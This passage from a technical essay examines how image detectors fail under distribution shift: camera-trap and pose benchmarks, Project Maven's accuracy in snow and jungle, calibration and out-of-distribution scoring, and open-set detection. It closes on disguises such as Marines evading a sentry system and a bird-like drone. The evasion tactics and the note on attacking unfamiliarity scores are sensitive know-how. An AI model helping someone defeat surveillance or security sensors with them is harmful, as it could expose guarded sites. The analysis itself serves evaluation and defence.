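*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a larger version of this test with 182 species. The split has 243 cameras for training and 48 different ones for testing, according to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021). The many training cameras are meant to let a model learn which features of an animal stay constant from one camera to the next. The score gives every species equal weight, so good results on common deer can't hide failures on a rare cat. An average over all alarms at a fence can hide failures on intruders, because intruders are rare.

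Moving to a new region is even harder, because the animals change as well as the scenery. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically". To address this, they use a general detector, trained on many regions, to find animals, and then train a second model on a small set of labelled local images to identify the species.

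### Familiar objects at odd angles

An object's pose can mislead a model as badly as its surroundings can. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, to generate pictures against a plain background. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, was right 83% of the time when the objects appeared at ordinary angles. When the researchers placed and rotated the objects at random, it was right 3% of the time for the median object.

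The 97% error rate on random poses is not one that anyone would meet in practice, because those poses include buses on their roofs and trucks so distant that they cover few pixels. In a more informative test, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier had recognised, changed one angle or position at a time, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The typical value was about 8 degrees for tilting the object forwards or backwards. Ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, caused far fewer errors, as one would expect if the model had memorised particular views.

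Detectors can also fail on unusual poses. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.9 and showed them to YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs. YOLOv3 got 75.5% of them wrong. They did not test images of people, so applying the result to someone crawling or hanging from a fence is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because photographers mostly take pictures of people standing, walking and sitting.

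For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid volunteers to photograph ordinary objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomised the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. They collected 50,000 images in 313 classes. On the 113 of the classes that also appear in ImageNet, the standard training set of the time, leading models performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues call the models detectors, but they were classifiers. In other respects the photographs were easier than ImageNet's, since the objects were mostly centred and unobstructed.

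### Large models have closed one of these gaps

The ObjectNet result is now out of date for the largest models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes Meta's image models, trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures. They classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class, without training on the benchmark's labels. The largest scores 88.2% on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, slightly above its 85.4% on ImageNet. On all 313 ObjectNet classes it scores 79.0%.

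The smallest model in the family, with about a twentieth as many parameters in the part that processes images as the largest, scores 78.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on the shared ObjectNet classes. A gap of 6.5 points therefore remains in a model of the size that might fit inside a camera. Both the largest and smallest models do much worse at naming species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, scoring 41.1% and 25.9% respectively. Training on very large datasets has taught these models to recognize a chair from behind, but not to recognize thousands of rarer things.

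Open-vocabulary detectors, which take their classes as typed words instead of a fixed list, commonly build on image-and-text models of this kind, so they should inherit much of this tolerance for odd backgrounds and angles. It is less clear how much of it carries over to a camera watching a fence, because finding a person 16 pixels tall behind a branch is a different task from classifying a centred teapot. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that combine images and language, cautions that models with strong results on familiar test data may degrade sharply under unusual lighting and viewpoints.

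In robotics, *Do What You Say* (2025) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The best method succeeded more than 91% of the time with reworded instructions, but only 45% of the time under a severe visual change. These figures don't carry over to detectors, because controlling an arm is harder than drawing a box around an object. However, the models were again most sensitive to changes in viewpoint and background. In wildlife monitoring, *WildIng* (2026) presents a model built to cope with a change of region, and one of its two test sets is the image collection Beery and colleagues released in 2018.

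### A missile seen from above

The military evidence is less controlled. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program learned from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was 90%.

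This is the same pose problem as with the school bus, but the object is a weapon. However, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show how much each contributed. Simpson didn't give the number of trials, and said only that the program had done well under the original conditions. The result is best treated as a credible report of a large failure whose size is known only very roughly.

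### Maven in the jungle and the snow

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses trained models to find objects in drone video and, later, satellite images. Its most quoted accuracy figures come from Bloomberg in 2024. York (2024) repeats them in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%, dropping to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* also credits Bloomberg for the 60% and 84% figures, and adds that the soldiers were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data came mostly from deserts.

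Out of 100 tanks, the analysts would fail to identify 16, Maven would fail to identify 40, and Maven in snow would fail to identify 70. Comparing Maven in snow with the analysts may be unfair, because neither account gives a figure for the analysts in snow, and white paint on a white field is hard for people to see too. The accounts also don't state how many images the test used or what happened when a picture contained no tank. Those missing results matter because a system that identifies 60% of tanks can still be useless if it also marks thousands of barns as tanks.

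Katrina Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models failed to recognise objects in snow, and they could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not help judge whether a strike had worked. Manson covered the system for Bloomberg in 2024 and has since published a book, *Project Maven* (2026). Her later figures continue that reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

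Maven was unreliable even before the scenery changed. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong on its first deployment, in Somalia. The boxes marking detections flickered on and off because the software processed each video frame separately, as Manson explained to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Yet during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. A detector that is often wrong can still be useful alongside human screeners, provided that someone has time to check its mistakes.

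The American military responded in Ukraine by gathering more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and having the software's suppliers retrain their models on them. Manson told Jon Bateman, in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon retrained algorithms overnight. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for use in Ukraine, which suggests that few of the existing ones worked well there.

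The retraining helped, though nobody has published by how much. Manson says the scores started to come back up, but that this took time. Kraus recounts that by May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing Maven-assisted locations to the Ukrainians. It passed 70 on some days and 267 on its record day. Those counts show that people found the system useful, but they don't measure its accuracy, because analysts were checking the detections and combining them with other intelligence.

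The 60% Bloomberg reported might be the level the system recovered to after retraining, since the figure was published two years later. If so, the new data lifted the system well above 30% but left it 24 points behind the analysts, and snow remained a problem. But the secondhand accounts don't date the test, so the figure could also describe an earlier version.

### How far more data helps

More training data has sometimes helped, but the kind of data matters more than the amount. Training on billions of captioned images closed the ObjectNet gap, and a few months of satellite pictures made Maven usable in a country where it had been failing. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each of their training cameras, and accuracy at new cameras went from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%. The second doubling added little because it mostly supplied more pictures of the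 same ten backgrounds. Going from two cameras to ten didn't help much either, though they expected a far larger number to narrow the gap between familiar and new cameras.

They also estimated that a classifier needed about 500 training examples of a species to reach a given error at familiar cameras, and about 10,000 to reach the same error at new ones. This 20-fold difference is a rough estimate, since the fitted lines explain only about a quarter of the variation in the data. But it suggests that labelling a modest number of pictures at the site itself may be cheaper than labelling many more elsewhere.

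Collecting training images from a site also takes time. Beery and colleagues found that splitting their data by date made the task even harder, because vegetation and animals changed with the seasons. A detector trained on images of a site from May to August has not seen it with bare trees or snow, and collecting images from every season takes a year. The military's attempt to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan has been slower. It began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale in 2023. By the summer of 2025, its algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data, and that a drop of sea spray on a boat's only lens could interrupt the tracking.

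Someone also has to label the images. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, some of whom got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the pictures. The American agency that now oversees part of the project has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Military units also struggle to share and combine the data they already hold, as an Air Force general complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

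Rare targets are a harder problem. Nobody can collect images of Russian missile launchers as easily as a self-driving car company collects images of pedestrians. At two real crossings a year, a decade of footage from the entire South Korean front would contain about 20 examples, most of them blurry, while a single outpost produces hundreds of false alarms a day. Training on local data can therefore reduce false alarms fairly quickly, by teaching a detector what the herons and branches at a site look like, but it can do very little about misses because hardly any examples of real intruders exist. The army can film soldiers climbing the fence, but this footage will include only the ways of climbing that somebody thought of.

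Artificial images are the obvious substitute, and Alcorn and colleagues tested one version of the idea. They added computer-generated pictures of their 30 objects in random poses to the training data of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Its error on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, not used in training, the error only fell from 99.8% to 89.2%. The model had learned what those particular buses and trucks look like upside down, but very little of that carried over to other objects of the same class. A modern model trained on thousands of artificial objects would presumably do better. Even so, models should not be tested only on the artificial objects used to train them, since that test would have made this method look like a success.

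Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven for its first years, concluded from the shortage of realistic data that the only way to improve the software was to use it in real wars before it was ready, according to Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. He had a point, because no archive of desert footage would have prepared Maven for Ukraine. But if a system gets its training data from deployment, it will perform worst in the first weeks, when a surprise attack would come.

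An opponent can also keep changing the scenes a detector meets. Each round of retraining leaves some scenes on which the detector fails, and the opponent can look for them after the engineers have finished. US Marines found several in a trial of one system by moving in ways that its training data didn't contain. Changing how a person walks or how a vehicle is covered takes minutes. But adapting Maven to Russian tanks in Ukraine took at least weeks, even with US satellites and help from the largest software companies, and those tanks were not disguised as anything else.

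## Whether a detector can tell that an input is unfamiliar

After a change of sensor, the Air Force recogniser was right about 25% of the time but had a confidence of 90%. Major General Simpson worried more about the confidence than the accuracy, and called the program "confidently wrong", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. If the confidence had dropped along with the accuracy, users would have been warned and could have gone back to examining the pictures themselves. Simpson described a test, not a deployment, although Military Times has since written that the program scored 25% in real conditions.

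To get a warning that an input is unfamiliar, engineers can correct the detector's confidence score so that it matches the actual share of right answers, or compute a second score that measures how unusual the input is. Both methods help somewhat, but mostly with objects the detector has already found.

### When a score of 0.9 means 90%

Calibration is agreement between confidence scores and the actual share of correct answers. In a perfectly calibrated detector, 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score *s*:

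P(correct | score = s) = s

To measure how far a detector is from this, engineers sort its N boxes into bins by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9. For each bin *b* they compare the average score, conf(b), with the share of correct boxes, acc(b). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose 800 boxes have an average score of 0.95 and 90% are correct, while another 200 have an average score of 0.60 and 40% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. If 90% was the Air Force program's average score and all its answers fell into one bin, its ECE was 0.65. This is only one reading of a spoken remark, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is very large on any reading.

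A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. If 30% of all boxes are correct and the detector gives every box a score of 0.3, its ECE is zero, yet the scores can't be used to tell a man from a tarpaulin. ECE is also calculated only from the boxes a detector draws, so missing a person entirely doesn't affect it.

Distribution shift usually makes calibration worse. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a classifier trained on digits from scanned mail and photographs of house numbers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 1.5% on images of the same kinds, but 16.2% on a different collection of handwritten digits.

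The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by a constant T. In a detector that converts each raw score to a confidence separately, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence for a raw score of 3 from 0.95 to 0.82. Dividing a positive raw score can't lower its confidence below 0.5, however, so no temperature would bring a confidence of 0.9 down to 0.25. That would also require subtracting something from the raw score.

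Engineers need labelled images from the new site to choose the right constants, but a new site has none. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors that move between settings, describes recalibration without such labels as difficult. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes estimating the model's accuracy from unlabelled images of the new setting, so the corrected scores can be no more reliable than that estimate.

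Even perfect recalibration leaves the boxes in the same order, so the man who scored below the tarpaulin still does. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the boxes less accurate. In another experiment, a detector applied to a new set of driving images failed mainly by missing objects. Both experiments used thresholds set on ordinary data, which don't guarantee any particular miss rate when the kind of image changes.

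### Why confidence can stay high

Many classifiers, and detectors such as Faster R-CNN, convert the raw scores z of all classes together using a function called softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores. If "vehicle" has a raw score of 10 and "person" has 5, the confidence in "vehicle" is 0.993. If the scores are −10 and −15, the confidence is still 0.993, although the image matches neither class well.

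Sigmoid scores, which YOLO detectors compute separately for each class, don't have this flaw because they can all be low at once. But nothing in training ensures that they will be low for an unfamiliar object. Training constrains the raw score only for inputs similar to the training images. For other inputs, the score still depends on the patterns learned from those images, and a stronger match gives a higher score even when the object is something else. If a stripe or outline raises the raw score from 3 to 6, the confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.998.

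In networks built from the most common kinds of layer, moving an input ever further in one direction eventually makes the raw scores grow in proportion to the distance. One class's score then usually grows faster than the others, and its softmax score approaches 1. Camera pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far a real picture can move, but even a small change can put it on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

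*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane a cat or a dog if the airplane has a feature that separates the two. Learning how airplanes differ from both animals would not have helped the model tell cats from dogs.

### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

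An out-of-distribution score measures how well an input fits the training data. Engineers typically set a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and the system flags any input that scores below it.

Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen ordinary input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as ordinary when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better.

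The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its top class. A low score flags the input as possibly unfamiliar. But the score measures uncertainty about which known class is right, and that uncertainty can be high for ordinary inputs. It therefore flags a distant shape at dusk that could be a person or a post, but misses an unfamiliar airplane that the classifier confidently labels a cat.

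The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax discards their overall level:

energy = −log Σ_k e^(z_k)

Raw scores of 10 and 5 give an energy of about −10, while raw scores of −10 and −15 give an energy of about +10. Softmax gives both pairs the same probabilities, but energy distinguishes them because it is high when no class matches well. This method fails when an unfamiliar object strongly matches a known class, because the high raw score makes the energy low.

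Distance scores ignore the classes' raw scores and look at features, the list of numbers that a layer inside the network computes for an image or a box. The Mahalanobis distance compares the feature vector *h* with the average vector μ_c of each known class, and keeps the smallest result:

D(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and Σ⁻¹ rescales the distance to account for that variation. If one feature normally varies by 4 and another by 1, a deviation of 4 adds 1 to D in the first feature and 16 in the second. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to, say, the fifth-closest training example, without assuming anything about averages.

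Measuring an input's distance from the known classes fails to reveal an unfamiliar object when the network has never learned the features that distinguish it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'.

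It can also fail when thousands of irrelevant features obscure the useful ones. In tests on four larger classifiers, keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the choice that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made results worse on others.

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) compared all of these scores on the boxes of a Faster R-CNN detector. They used one version trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC, 20 classes) and one trained on driving scenes (BDD100K). The unfamiliar objects in the results below came from COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. PLUM is their own distance score.

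| Score | Everyday photos, AUROC | Everyday photos, FPR95 | Driving scenes, AUROC | Driving scenes, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 83.2% | 72.0% | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 57.4% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.0% | 96.9% | 88.1% | 57.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7% | 60.3% | 90.1% | 42.5% |
| PLUM | 91.5% | 44.2% | 95.1% | 24.4% |

The Mahalanobis distance is nearly useless at flagging unfamiliar inputs for one detector, but it beats both the softmax and energy scores for the other. Testing only one of the detectors would therefore have led to the wrong general conclusion.

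Lee and colleagues attribute much of the problem to box size. Small boxes, and boxes cut off by the edge of the picture, look unusual even when they contain familiar objects. With one threshold for all boxes, the share of ordinary boxes flagged as unfamiliar ranged from almost none to 20% across groups of boxes for the photograph detector, and up to 37% for the driving detector. Intruders tend to appear small and to enter at the edge of the picture, so a detector watching a fence would flag their boxes least reliably.

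PLUM compares each box only with ordinary boxes that are similar in size and touch the edge in the same way. For the photograph detector, grouping by size alone raised the average AUROC from 74.2% to 91.8% without changing the features. The layer that supplies the features also matters. With the size correction, features from the last general-purpose layer gave 93.0%, while those from the final layer before the class scores gave only 65.0%.

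This qualifies Li and colleagues' argument that there is no simple fix because training does not require a classifier to learn what makes unknown objects different. The final layers do seem to discard that information, but much of it is often still present a few layers earlier. In one of the published examples, PLUM flags a giraffe that the detector labels as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but misses a zebra that is also labelled as a horse.

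### Unknown objects that get no box

All the box scores above apply only to boxes that the detector has drawn, and it may never draw one around an unknown object. In training, everything without a hand-drawn box counts as background, including any camels in the photographs, so the detector learns to give such objects low scores.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, examined how often this happens in the benchmark that Lee and colleagues later used. The driving version of Faster R-CNN drew no box in 59% of the unfamiliar images from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, so the AUROC for that test describes only the other 41%. A detector can even get a good result when it misses a camel and mistakes a shadow for a car, as long as the score flags the false car.

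Some of the benchmark's supposedly unfamiliar images also showed people or dining tables, which the photograph detector had learned. Montoya and colleagues removed these images and sorted the rest by similarity to the training classes. They then tested three detector designs with a range of scores and counted how many unknown objects each combination found.

On average, the methods for flagging unfamiliar objects found about 14% of the "near" unknowns, such as zebras and foxes for a detector trained on horses and dogs. Of the most dissimilar objects, methods that scored the detector's outputs found about 3%, and methods that scored its features found about 9%. Very dissimilar inputs are generally easier to flag in image classification, but they were harder to flag here because the detectors drew no box around most of them. The detectors drew boxes around near unknowns more often, but also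 mistook them for known classes more often.

Open-set object detectors are meant to draw boxes around objects of any kind and label those outside their known classes "unknown". Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, tested five such methods on COCO-Open, a set of 890 photographs in which they had labelled 1,853 unknown objects by hand. The best method found 39.2% of the unknown objects, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box fits. Ordinary confidence scores don't help much in telling unknown objects from background, because the scores for the two largely overlap.

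The best method, NAN-SPOT, adds a small model to a standard detector to estimate whether a box contains any object. The model uses the confidence score, the size and position of the box, and the average strength of the active units in the last hidden layer. Training takes minutes and a few hundred images, but someone must first label unknown objects in those images. The result depends on more than one of these inputs, since recall falls to 37.4% without the hidden-layer measure and to 34.7% without the confidence score.

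The methods differed more in how often they labeled an unknown object as a known class. NAN-SPOT did so 308 times, and CAT, the worst method, did so 4,131 times. CAT's count exceeds the number of unknown objects, so it must include more than one box on some objects.

*Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that a method can raise its recall by proposing more boxes. It allows at most 100 boxes per image, and Zhang and colleagues also kept 100. COCO-Open has about two unknown objects per image, so even a method that found all of them with 100 boxes would leave a guard with many useless boxes.

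Results are better when the unknown object belongs to a familiar group, such as a new type of vehicle for a vehicle detector. This is a more realistic task for a sentry than finding every object in a photograph. *Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method had an average precision of 38.6% on unknown types of animal, 40.5% on unknown birds, 19.8% on unknown vehicles and 13.0% on unknown traffic signs. It scored 42.5% on known vehicles and 51.3% on known signs.

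A detector may draw several overlapping candidate boxes around one object and label some known and others unknown. One method groups these boxes, computes a single energy-type score for the whole region, and removes the labels that conflict with it. In the same comparison, FCOS, an ordinary detector, scored slightly higher than this method on unknown animals, at 41.8%, but much worse on known ones. Several specialised methods scored below 20% on unknown animals, so a label such as "open-set" in a product description is weak evidence of performance.

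Another approach is to check the detector's output with a second model. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) gives the name of each class the detector has predicted as text to SAM3, a general image model, and checks the detector's boxes against the objects SAM3 finds. This could catch the giraffe labelled as a horse, but it can't recover the camel, because it checks only boxes the detector has drawn.

### From 43,200 flags to 144 events

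Scoring the whole frame avoids the need for a box and makes the number of flags easy to calculate. In another invented example, a camera runs at 10 frames a second and the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary frames. The system flags the other 5%, which is 43,200 frames a day, or one every two seconds on average, even if nothing unusual happens.

Nobody can check that many frames, so a practical system would group them into events. How much this helps depends on how the flags are spread over time. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, most flags would stand alone, and merging consecutive ones would still leave about 41,000 events a day. But flags come in runs, just as false alarms do. With runs of 30 seconds, the 43,200 flags would make 144 events a day, or one every ten minutes on average. A site with 100 such cameras would have 14,400 events a day.

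Grouping flags into events can also hide an intruder. All 43,200 flags could come from one bank of fog that lasts 72 minutes. A guard would get one event, look at a grey picture and close it. If a man walked through the fog half an hour later, the frames showing him would be added to the event the guard had already closed.

Reducing this to one 30-second event per camera per day would require a threshold that accepts 99.965% of ordinary frames. That threshold would also accept more of the unfamiliar frames, but FPR95 does not show how many more because it is measured only at the 95% setting.

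Scoring boxes doesn't avoid the base-rate problem either. The driving benchmark used by Lee and colleagues has 206,339 ordinary boxes and 2,382 unfamiliar ones from COCO. At the 95% setting, PLUM would flag about 10,300 of the ordinary boxes and 1,800 of the unfamiliar ones, so about 15% of the flags would be correct. If unfamiliar objects were 100 times rarer, about one flag in 570 would be correct.

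### Referral and drift

These scores may be most useful for deciding which images a person should look at. Predicting the detector's errors directly would work better for that purpose, because many unfamiliar images are harmless and detectors also miss people in familiar ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a model to predict when YOLOv8 had missed somebody. The model compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and rejects the image when the two don't match.

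They set the threshold so that it wrongly rejected about 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. On everyday photographs from COCO, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the images and 84.5% of those in the accepted images. When they used standard out-of-distribution scores to reject images instead, YOLOv8 found only about 65% of the people in the accepted images. This suggests that on familiar kinds of pictures, an unfamiliarity score is a poor predictor of whether the detector has missed someone.

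The 84.5% excludes people in the rejected images, so the gain is real only if somebody checks those images. The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, with the threshold unchanged. Across six kinds, YOLOv8 found an average of 34.2% of the people in images the new method accepted, compared with 32.8% in images a nearest-neighbour score accepted. For bad weather, which matters most at a fence, the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%.

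Drift, a gradual or sudden change in what a camera sees, is easier to detect because the system doesn't have to judge any single frame correctly. In the example above, an ordinary day brings 144 events. If these occur independently, the daily count will usually stay within about 12 of that, so 200 events in a day would be good evidence that something had changed. Engineers would then have a reason to label a few hundred recent frames and check whether the detector has become worse. The count alone can't show this, since fresh snow might alter every frame without hiding anybody.

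A frame score is much less suited to spotting one intruder. The standing person in the earlier example, at 33 by 10 pixels, covers about 0.016% of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame. He will hardly affect a score that summarises the whole picture, while a change in the light will affect it a lot.

### Which unfamiliar data, and whose choice

A published AUROC also depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers chose. Lee and colleagues checked whether PLUM was reacting to objects at all by applying it to patches of empty background. For the photograph detector with OpenImages as the unfamiliar set, PLUM distinguished background patches in the familiar and unfamiliar sets with an AUROC of 73.5%, where 50% would mean no difference, so part of its good result there comes from the style of the photographs. At a fence, ordinary and unusual frames come from the same camera, so that part of the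 advantage would disappear.

An attacker can also target the unfamiliarity score. Softmax, energy and distance scores are all computed from numbers inside the network, so an attacker with a copy of the model can work out how a change in the pixels affects both the confidence score and the unfamiliarity score. The attacker can then search for a change that makes the detector err without causing a flag. *HALO* (2025), which proposes a more robust method, cites a paper on this weakness titled "Your out-of-distribution detection method is not robust!" The extra score still makes the attack harder, because the change must both cause an error and avoid a flag.

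An attacker doesn't need a copy of the model to get past an unfamiliarity score, because a hostile input can still look familiar. A van of a common make, or a man dressed like the contractors who mow the strip every week, fits the training data very well, so even a score that works perfectly will let both through.

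## Disguises, decoys and signs

An intruder can mislead a detector with a disguise by making a good guess about what the model responds to, whereas an adversarial pattern has to be computed. Soldiers have long hidden behind branches and built dummy vehicles to deceive human observers. Similar tricks work on software, including some that wouldn't fool a guard.

### Eight Marines and a robot

The best-known example comes from Squad X, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA lists autonomous threat detection for infantry squads as one of its aims. Phil Root, who managed Squad X, told the story to the defence analyst Paul Scharre for Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

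A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root remembered hearing them giggle the whole time. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. The article doesn't describe what the other three did.

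Nobody has published details of the model, so the reasons for its failure are partly guesswork, but each disguise removed a different cue. A somersaulting man is in full view, and as large and warm as a walking man. But he has no gait, and his outline is roughly as wide as it is tall, whereas a walking man is about three times as tall as he is wide. The box hid the body, so the only remaining sign of a person was movement. The fir tree broke up the man's outline and made him look like something the model had probably learned to treat as background.

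These failures need different remedies. The somersaults are a case of distribution shift, and footage of people rolling and crawling should help a detector recognise them. More footage of people would do little about the box, because the picture shows only cardboard. A simple motion trigger could catch it, since boxes don't normally cross open ground, but a detector that discards everything unlike a person would discard that alarm too.

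The somersaults also show that a detector can keep missing the same person. If the men took five minutes to cover the 300 metres and the detector analysed 10 frames a second, it had 3,000 chances to detect each man. Whatever made it miss him in one frame must have been present in nearly all the others.

Root's recollection is the only source for the trial, and no data from it appear to be public. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field tests with Marines in California, using cameras, ground radar and electronic surveillance, but doesn't mention the trial. Those tests took place in desert and mock city blocks, so the fir tree in Root's account suggests the trial was held elsewhere. It is therefore unclear which sensors the Marines evaded.

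Eight attempts are also too few to estimate the detection probability precisely. If the attempts were independent, zero detections would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a detection probability of up to 31%. If each pair moved together, there were at most six independent attempts, which raises the limit to 39%.

A bigger gap is the lack of a control. The article doesn't report how many false alarms the system raised, or whether it could detect a Marine who walked up to it normally on the seventh day, and a sensor that wasn't working would have produced the same result.

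Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial doesn't show what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since then. But he expects there will always be edge cases and that opponents will keep adapting. The trial supports that expectation fairly well, because the Marines needed only a day to find several weaknesses.

### A drone that registers as a bird

A startup called Ornadyne wants to sell the military a drone that resembles a bird so that detection systems ignore it. The drone, called the O1, weighs one pound (about 450 grams) and flaps its wings instead of spinning propellers. According to The Vanguard USA, a news site, it flew on 17 September 2026 at "Game of Drones", a test event at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Ornadyne's chief executive said that other companies' sensors there registered it as a bird rather than a drone.

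He made the claim in a press release from the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff organised the event, so it can look more official than it is. The release doesn't name the sensors, and it includes no confirmation of the result from a government evaluator. The company also has an interest in the claim. Autonomy Global's *As The Crow Flies* reports that Ornadyne was months old when it showed the O1 at a 2026 trade event and wants the military to have the drone within a year.

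It isn't clear what the sensors did. One sensor might never have picked up such a small object, while another might have tracked it and labelled it a bird. Only the second result would show that the disguise worked. To tell which occurred, the testers would have to fly an ordinary drone of the same size along the same route. They may already have useful records, because DVIDS's *'Game of Drones' highlights Edwards Air Force Base*, about an earlier event in the series, quotes a colonel saying its purpose is to collect operational test data.

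The claim is still plausible. Some radars distinguish small drones from birds partly by the rapid flicker that spinning propellers add to the echo, and flapping wings don't produce that flicker. Designers of counter-drone systems also have a strong reason to filter out birds, which often cause false alarms.

Suppose a site's sensors track 2,000 birds a day. A filter that passes 1% of them to the operator cuts the false alarms from 2,000 to 20, and it might still pass 95% of ordinary drones. But if a drone looks exactly like a bird to the sensors, the filter will pass only 1% of those drones too. More generally, let F be the share of birds that cause an alarm and D the detection probability for the imitation. Then

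D ≤ F + g

where g is the largest gap between the chances that an imitation and a real bird produce any given set of sensor readings. For a perfect copy, g is zero. The operator could then detect half the imitations only by also checking half the birds, or 1,000 a day. Tightening the filter until it passes 0.1% of birds would leave just two false alarms a day, but it would also cut the detection probability for the copy to 0.1%.

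No real drone copies a bird perfectly. Ornadyne says it can match the colour, wingspan and silhouette of a local species, but a drone disguised as a crow would still be behaving unusually for a crow if it circled a runway for an hour at midnight. A system that follows each object for long enough could use that behaviour to increase g.

The same trade-off applies to the herons that a detector on the Korean border might discard, and to dogs and deer at other fences. Filtering out a common class gives an opponent a reason to imitate it, and that reason grows as the filter improves. The filter is usually still worth having, because an operator with 2,000 false alarms a day will miss ordinary drones as well as disguised ones.

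People also ignore things that look familiar. Ornadyne's chief technology officer says humans can mistake the O1 for a bird, and Forces News describes a Chinese surveillance drone that is hard to tell from a real bird at a distance. In 2020, South Korean soldiers, rather than software, mistook a man in a river for floating debris.

### Tyres, paint and inflatable aircraft

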